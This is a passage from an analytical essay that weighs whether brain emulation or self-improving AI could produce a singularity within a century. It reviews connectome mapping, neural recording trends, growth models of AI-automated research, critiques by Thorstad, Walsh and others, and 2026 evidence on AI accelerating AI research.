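Only the second premise gives a timeframe, "before long", by which Chalmers means within centuries. Whether emulation could arrive within 50 to 100 years depends on what the work involves. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe that work in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*, written after an Oxford workshop with experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that cause behavior, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the behavior. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report that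 it had none.

The first of the roadmap's three stages is scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers across, and the workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should cover 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. A human brain contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size, so at one byte each the images would fill a billion one-terabyte disks.

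In the second stage, software turns the images into a model. It aligns the slices, corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the cell types. It then estimates how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds to its inputs. The resulting inventory of the brain's parts is far smaller than the images. The third stage is to run the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that simulating the body and environment would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain.

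Emulating a brain requires a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbors. The behavior of the whole should then emerge, even without a theory of intelligence. But this works only if the modeler can safely ignore details below some level. Engineers can predict what a computer will do without tracking its electrons, for example. Predicting a turbulent fluid requires following its smallest eddies, and if the brain is similar, emulation may be infeasible.

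Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 possible levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum physics. Most workshop participants thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. The table gives the memory and speed needed to emulate a human brain at five of the levels, and the year a computer that fast would cost $1 million. The first two dates come from the roadmap and are based on computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, the rate for supercomputers, or every 6.4 years, the rate for ordinary computers. The last column starts from the price of AI chips in 2026 and uses the recent growth in their computing power per dollar, which is 49 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years.

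| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Fast trend | Slow trend | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2031 |
| 5 | Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2054 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2071 |
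| 8 | Also proteins and their states | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 | 2083 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 | 2175 |

The figures for levels 5 and below exceed most estimates of the computing power needed just to match what the brain does. Even so, every level except the last becomes affordable before 2126 on all three trends. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slow trend, meeting that date requires a budget of $1 billion, which brings level 5 forward from 2068 to 2049.

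Processor speed is no longer the main constraint on running such models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single advanced chip can perform. But they estimate that it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Large clusters of chips have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain. Those networks used simplified neurons and couldn't reproduce a human brain's wiring, because nobody has mapped it.

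### Recording living neurons

Modelers also need to know how living neurons behave, to set the model's parameters and check its output. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from about five decades and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted that it would reach about 1,000 within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) concludes that the prediction has largely held, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

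Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. According to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Stevenson first revised it to six years, then to between 4.5 and 5.6, depending on the statistical model. These figures are for electrodes, which detect a neuron's electrical signals directly. The doubling time is about two years for optical imaging, in which researchers make neurons glow when they are active and film them through a microscope.

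The largest optical recordings now cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of those in a mouse's brain. They typically capture only one to 30 images a second, so they miss many individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues measure recording capacity by multiplying the number of neurons by the effective sampling rate. They find that it rose about 100-fold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years. If it had doubled every year, as Kurzweil believed scanning tools were doing, it would have risen 130,000-fold.

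*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) extrapolates these trends and estimates that recording the whole mouse brain is between two decades and a century away. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 86,000 times as many as the largest mouse recordings have captured. Reaching that number would take 33 years if the number of recorded neurons doubled every two years, and 121 years if it doubled every 7.4 years.

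Both figures are probably too optimistic, because there are physical limits on recording a living brain. Light scatters in tissue, and electrodes push tissue aside. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even a worm's. A human emulation would therefore have to rely mainly on maps of dead brains and on rules for inferring a neuron's behavior from its structure.

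### From a worm to a cubic millimeter

Maps of the brain's wiring, called connectomes, have improved more steadily. The first was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimeter long and has about 300 neurons. A team led by John White published it in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand with colored pens on printed photographs. In 2024 researchers published a map of the complete brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed, with about 166,700 neurons. Google produced it with the Janelia research campus and other partners, and presented it in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

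The largest volume of mammalian brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced them, and people have checked only a small fraction. In a similar volume of human cortex, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

A human brain is about 1.4 million times the size of a cubic millimeter, so mapping a whole brain would take a little over 20 doublings of the mapped volume. If the largest mapped volume doubled every year from 2025, the first complete human map would arrive in 2045, or in 2066 if it doubled every two years. Going from the worm map to the female fly map took 38 years and nine doublings in the number of neurons, or 4.3 years per doubling. At that pace, the human map would arrive in about 2113.

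Cost trends suggest similar dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has halved about every 5.3 years since 1986. If this continued, a human map would cost $100 billion in about 2059 and $1 billion in about 2094. Human neurons are much larger and more branched than those of a fish larva, so each would cost more than $100 to map today.

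Progress could also be faster than either calculation implies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so spending could grow substantially. Much of the recent saving came from AI that traces neurons automatically, and the latest methods make about 90% fewer of the most important errors than earlier ones. Storage is a lesser problem. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometer resolution would take up to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes, but new compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

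### From a map to a working brain

Emulating a nervous system takes much more than a complete map of it, as the worm shows. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate right away. The worm's wiring had been public for 22 years by then, and any modern computer can run a model of 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but does not yet learn or find its way by smell and temperature as real worms do. A later model, BAAIWorm, reproduces simple sensing and a realistic zigzag movement.

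The modelers lack data on how the neurons affect one another. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one by one with light and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram predicted. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and the worm's genes encode over 300 signaling molecules of one such type alone. An electron microscope shows almost none of this chemical signaling. If these chemicals matter as much in people, a human emulation would need at least level 6 in the table and a way to measure them throughout the brain.

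In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems made the year's best-known attempt at brain emulation by connecting a model of all 139,255 neurons in the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which then walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), each neuron in the model simply adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, and the connections never change. The fly therefore cannot learn or form a memory, so it does not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone for an invertebrate, which requires learning. It also cannot pass a good test they suggested, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training.

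Realistic behavior alone can't confirm that a model is faithful to the brain it came from. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one. Since a worm has no legs, its wiring can't have contained the instructions for walking, so the trained network must have supplied them. The experiment does not show that the Eon fly works this way.

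The same caution applies to the online videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and other games, which spread after the male fly map was released. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of those demonstrations, the model did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The fly in the game *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

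No one has emulated a whole mouse brain. Modelers have built detailed simulations of pieces of mouse cortex, but they had to use statistical rules to fill in most of the connections.

### The complexity brake

Two critics of Kurzweil had predicted that brain science in general would progress slowly, as it has from the worm's map to a working worm. They were Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and paid for a large brain research institute, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that a singularity on Kurzweil's schedule would require understanding of the brain to accelerate dramatically, and that science does not progress this way. They pointed out that major insights come irregularly, and that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called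 this the complexity brake. Without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, they wrote, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, made a similar argument from experience as a biomedical engineer. The number of transistors on a chip was approaching the number of neurons in the brain, but neuroscientists had meanwhile learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor. Loeb compared this to space travel, where the goal moved away faster than rockets improved because astronomers kept discovering that the universe was larger than they had thought.

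Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which contains only about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are removed. Perhaps half of that concerns the brain, which is less than many large computer programs. He concluded that the brain must consist of a moderate number of patterns repeated many times, so researchers don't need a separate theory for each of its trillions of connections.

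This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit in the brain has its own design. It works less well against the complexity brake, because a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The worm's genome is much shorter than the human one, and biologists have had all of it since 1998, but they still can't explain how the worm's 300 neurons produce everything it does. The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns, so it is little help in emulating a particular adult.

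Allen and Greaves have been more accurate than Kurzweil about brain science. Recording capacity grew far more slowly than he expected, and models did not follow closely behind the data. But their conclusion about AI also depended on the assumption that people must understand cognition before they can build it, and progress in AI has since weakened that assumption. Neural networks reached human-level performance in many fields, although their designers took little from brain science beyond the idea of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. Loeb partly expected this, since he thought even networks of "1950s style neurons" would make whole professions obsolete.

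Machine learning also supports part of Kurzweil's reply. The program that trains a neural network is short, and nearly all of the finished network's complexity comes from its training data, much as most of an adult's knowledge comes from experience rather than genes. He was right that a compact design could produce a lot of intelligence, although engineers found theirs by trial and error rather than by studying the brain. The complexity brake could still matter if machine learning falls short of human ability in some important respect and only a better theory of cognition can close the gap.

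### Which is likely to come first

Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that AI might overtake brain emulation, and most experts now expect something similar. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) about computer systems capable of subjective experience, which could include both conscious AI and brain emulations. Participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first such system would probably come from machine learning. The median participant gave a 50 percent chance of any such system existing by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100, and 89 percent thought one was unlikely to appear before human-level AI.

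This is only indirect evidence about emulation, because the question was about experience and a participant who expected unconscious emulations would not have counted them. Caviola and Saad also warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Still, the result agrees with the figures on brain mapping, which imply that a human emulation will arrive in the second half of this century or later unless progress accelerates.

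The most likely cause of such an acceleration is AI. Software already does most neuron tracing, and better software could do more of the checking or learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry. Human-level AI could do much of the remaining research. Emulation would then result from human-level AI instead of helping to produce it, which reverses the order Kurzweil had in mind.

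Emulation therefore strengthens the case for a singularity mainly by offering a second way to complete step 2. Suppose that machine learning has an 80 percent chance of reaching human level by 2126, and that emulation would succeed by then in half of the cases where machine learning fails. The chance of completing step 2 would then rise from 80 to 90 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because if machine learning stalled, brain researchers would also lack the better AI tools that could speed up their work.

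## Whether machines that improve machines would produce runaway growth

Step 3 of the argument is the feedback that must follow if machine learning or brain emulation produces human-level AI. Chalmers divides this step into two premises. The extension premise is that AI will go from the human level to beyond the most intelligent person, and the amplification premise is that it will go from there to superintelligence.

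### Extension and amplification

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to have more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. A critic who rejects the premise would have to believe that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human designers run out of improvements at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds both implausible, and either would be a remarkable coincidence.

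The amplification premise needs a stronger assumption. If the first machine more intelligent than any person exceeds its designers by 10 percent, each later machine will exceed its own designer by as much only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in his argument. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, as in his example, gains of 10 percent per generation would reach it in 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107), or 98 years at two years per generation.

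Nobody knows how to measure a 10 percent gain in general intelligence, but Chalmers shows that the argument for runaway growth doesn't depend on that concept. It requires only an ability that machines can use to increase that same ability, such as programming, and a link between it and other abilities that matter, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be indirect, because a machine that programs very well but reasons poorly about biology might still build another machine that reasons well about it.

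### Shorter cycles and smaller gains

Chalmers adds rising intelligence to Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings, which concerned only speed. If each machine is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the design cycles last 2, 1, ½, ¼ … years, and intelligence passes every finite level within four years.

The laws of physics would interrupt this series early, since the 49th cycle would last about a fifth of a microsecond, too short for any factory to make a chip. But the conclusion holds under a much weaker assumption. If the cycles stopped shrinking at one month, 49 generations would still take only about seven and a half years.

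The gains could shrink instead of the cycles. Chalmers considers a 10 percent increase that leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. The first four generations provide nearly all of that. Faster machines would only reach the plateau sooner.

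Shrinking gains do not always produce a plateau. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, although its terms shrink toward zero. If successive generations of machines improved intelligence by 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would eventually exceed any level, but it would take about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to increase 100-fold. Growth without limit can therefore still be too slow to produce a singularity by 2126. The timing depends on how quickly the gains shrink compared with how quickly the generations follow one another.

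### A model of self-improving software

Economists who study research use an equation that handles both effects at once:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^φ.

Here A is the level of software, measured so that doubling A halves the computation needed for the same result. L is the amount of research labor, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number raises the rate by only 74 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate some of the work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects later progress. It is high when better software helps researchers make further improvements, and low or negative when they have used up the easy improvements. If φ is 1, a constant amount of research labor improves software by a constant percentage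 each year.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. The loop closes when AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k·A^(λ+φ),

where k is another constant. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. If λ + φ is greater than 1, the doublings keep getting shorter and growth is explosive. If the sum equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows one example of each kind, with λ at 0.8 and a first doubling that takes one year.

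| φ | λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

In the first row, A would become infinite after 3.4 years if nothing intervened. Yudkowsky's series is a more extreme case, with both exponents at 1. No choice of exponents gives a plateau like the one at 21 percent, which would require a separate limit on how good software can be.

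Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, and even in the slow case they would happen within 75 years. The next ten would take another 2,400 years. How much this slowdown matters depends on how many doublings superintelligence requires. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. With 200 geniuses, that is a thousand years of one person's thought in a second, a speedup of about 35 doublings. This would take 35 years with exponential growth at one doubling a year, and about 450,000 years in the slow case.

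So far, researchers are the model's only input to research. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, because testing a training method means training models with it. A simple way to include this computing power, E, is to replace L with L^α·E^(1−α), where α is labor's share. When E is fixed, the critical sum falls from λ + φ to αλ + φ. With α at one half, the sum for the explosive case in the table falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and that case takes 15 years to reach infinity instead of 3.4. The sum for the exponential case falls to 0.6, and its ten doublings take 47 years instead of ten.

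This version still assumes that researchers can make up for missing chips. If they can't, extra researchers add nothing and the supply of chips sets the pace. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) generalizes this point, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Building power plants and chip factories could be part of that last tenth.

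The computing bottleneck may be less severe, because more efficient software lets many experiments run on less computing power and better researchers waste fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to measure how easily labor can replace computing power. It could do so fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Computing budgets are growing for now, which hides the bottleneck but doesn't remove it.

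### Whether good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad makes the most detailed case against runaway growth. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes that runaway growth would follow. He argues that sustained growth at such rates is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that research gets harder over time, like fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues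 found that sustaining it took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad adds that AI researchers would also face falling productivity, since the difficulty lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them. He is right, but falling productivity does not by itself prevent explosive growth. In a closed loop the research force grows too, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors.

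In the growth model, that figure is the ratio λ/(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ exceeds 1. Computer chips, the best-known case of falling research productivity, are well inside the explosive range by this measure. If better chips could have done the design work themselves, the supply of designers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work.

They did not, and the calculation is a limited guide to the future. Better chips require factories that take years to build. Returns can also worsen, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The drug figures show that fields differ enormously, so a ratio for chips is weak evidence about the ratio for AI software.

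The same calculation helps judge a dispute between Thorstad and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains that Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so growth is proportional to the square of intelligence. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times as high after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

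Bostrom cited Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept capacity doubling every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, as Bloom and colleagues had shown. Thorstad is right, but correcting the error changes the result less than one might expect. With λ at 1, an 18-fold rise in effort lowers φ from 1 to about 0.8, and λ + φ from 2 to about 1.8.

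Thorstad's other objection, that Bostrom treats hardware capacity as if it were intelligence, is stronger. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

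Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raises the same objection to exponential growth in intelligence. The growth model avoids the problem because it measures how much research a machine does and how much computation the results save. But the model cannot be used to estimate how many doublings of software lead to superintelligence, and Thompson's results suggest the number could be large.

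Thorstad also argues that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. This is a strong objection to Bostrom, who expected the change to take minutes to years, but a weaker one to a forecast for the next century. Growth of a little over 7 percent a year would multiply intelligence a thousandfold before 2126.

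### Whether intelligence brings the ability to design intelligence

Chalmers offered little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to determine whether someone invents a computer or nothing important. Thorstad replies that this describes one moment, at the very beginning of computer science, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

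Both criticisms seem right. A single early success cannot show that returns will hold up over 49 generations. The proportionality thesis also received less scrutiny than it deserved when Chalmers's paper appeared. None of the 26 commentaries he replied to in 2012 focused on it, which disappointed him because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, and that no method of improvement can work forever. Chalmers replied to the first objection that his own premises rule out shrinking improvements. They do, but that doesn't show that the premises are true. He replied to the second that more intelligent machines would find new methods, so no single method has to last.

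A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences had found a better test of Good's argument. A superteacher is a teacher, trained by people, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is one of the things teachers do, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning is almost word for word the same as Good's, yet nobody expects the explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better as teachers, and that the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good can answer that machine designers, unlike teachers, can replace the brain they are working with. That answer is reasonable, but only evidence from AI research can confirm it.

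Walsh, an AI researcher, points to the same weakness. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves, "painfully". His "meta-intelligence" argument is that the ability to do a task differs from the ability to get better at it. People learn particular skills fairly easily, but find it hard to become better learners in general. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognizing speech and images, but this had not improved the methods for training them.

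Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, replies that a superintelligent machine would by definition also surpass people at AI research. This reply assumes that the machine already exists, so it does not explain how the loop starts. Yampolskiy concedes that the objection is probably the strongest of Walsh's six. The objection was also fair in 2016, when speech recognition programs could not write code. The systems of 2026 can write code and run experiments, so they partly have the ability Walsh found missing.

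Walsh's argument from diminishing returns is that if each improvement is half the size of the last, intelligence might never get beyond twice its starting level. Yampolskiy's infinite series was a reply to this. The other four arguments are weaker:

- **The fast-thinking dog.** Speed alone does not create intelligence, because a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training. A better answer is that the machines in question start with human ability, and a human researcher who thought a thousand times as fast would get a great deal more done.
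- **Human intelligence is not special.** Walsh sees no reason why the human level should be the point at which growth takes off. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation a machine can. But a cheap processor with unlimited memory can do so too, so this does not pick out the human level. A loop needs machines good enough to do AI research, and that threshold could lie somewhat below or above average human ability.
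- **Limits of intelligence.** Physics limits every thinking machine, and complex systems may have other limits that nobody has discovered. Yampolskiy replies that these may be far beyond anything people would notice. Walsh himself sees no reason to think that people are close to them.
- **Computational complexity.** Some problems have no general method of solution, and others become harder faster than any exponential growth in computing can match. Yampolskiy answers that a machine can be superintelligent without solving them.

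### Hanson's growth eras

In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson raised a different objection from his 1996 doubt about improvements getting ever harder. He argued that long-run trends already give reason to expect vastly greater mental capacities within a few centuries, without any special argument about machines designing machines. The number of human foragers doubled roughly every 100,000 years. After the invention of farming, the population doubled about every thousand years, and over the past century the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. If another change of the same size followed, the economy would double every few months or less. Hanson compared the number of doublings in each era and expected any such change to begin within a century or so.

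Chalmers replied that Hanson neglected how long the change would take. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), which would add only 90 points in 300 years. Economic and cultural development might do more, but they took about 100,000 years to produce a comparable increase in what humanity as a whole can do. In Chalmers's view, Hanson gave no reason to expect such an increase within centuries.

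The growth eras are a partial answer to this, because development sped up enormously twice. But two accelerations are a small sample for predicting a third, let alone its date, and neither came from more intelligent brains. Hanson's trend is therefore evidence that growth rates can jump when the means of growth change, but it doesn't show what would cause the next jump. Machines that do research are the most obvious candidate.

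### Estimates of the exponent

The growth model's outcome depends on whether λ + φ exceeds 1 for AI software. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/(1 − φ), the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought reviewed the evidence and used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8.

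The central value is barely above the threshold, and the range extends well above and below it. Davidson and Houlden also assumed that the ratio falls as software approaches its limits, so an explosion would fade. They gave a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Better estimates are hard to get because researchers disagree about how fast AI software has improved. Estimates of algorithmic progress include 1.6-fold, threefold and 60-fold a year. If research effort has doubled every year, these figures imply ratios of 0.7, 1.6 and 5.9, so whether the calculation predicts explosive growth depends on which estimate is used. The effects of researchers and chips are also difficult to separate, because laboratories increased both at the same time. The question was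 still open in July 2026. In METR's *Notes* (2026), a series of short research updates from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The loop cannot start until AI does a substantial part of the research. By 2026, AI had taken over much of the programming. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to its software as before they had AI. If people write no more code by hand than they used to, AI writes at least seven eighths of the new code.

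Writing eight times as much code does not make research eight times as fast, because the extra code is usually less valuable than the code people would have written anyway. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model at about fourfold. Only four of 18 staff members thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

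People often misjudge their own productivity, so controlled comparisons would be more convincing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the AI models of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down, but its newer data suggest that later models speed them up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. This is consistent with the growth model, in which, with λ at 0.8, doubling research labor speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and quadrupling it by a factor of three. Either would be a one-time increase unless each new AI model added to it.

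Measures of what AI can do have risen faster since the first models that reason step by step before answering appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves, including linear and hyperbolic ones, by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Human researchers developed the reasoning technique, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI is speeding up its own improvement.

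Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Benchmarks may also exaggerate these abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The benchmark trends imply tasks 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those observed at Google. According to Naam, the gap is widening, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, AI can take over many pieces of research before it can take over whole projects, and people remain a bottleneck for longer.

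### The acceleration at OpenAI

The most striking sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures as a step toward shared limits on the pace of AI development. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss is the key to understanding progress in AI.

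overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

METR analyzed the data for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

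Self-improving AI is one possible cause, but the jump seems too large for it to be the main one. With λ at 0.8, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 11 to make progress seven times as fast, but the estimated productivity multipliers are between two and four. Larger training runs also reduce the loss, even without better software.

The jump would also look bigger if progress before it had been slow. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform*, the user gw (2026) offers an explanation of this kind. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. This let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described the model of that period as two years of research coming to fruition together.

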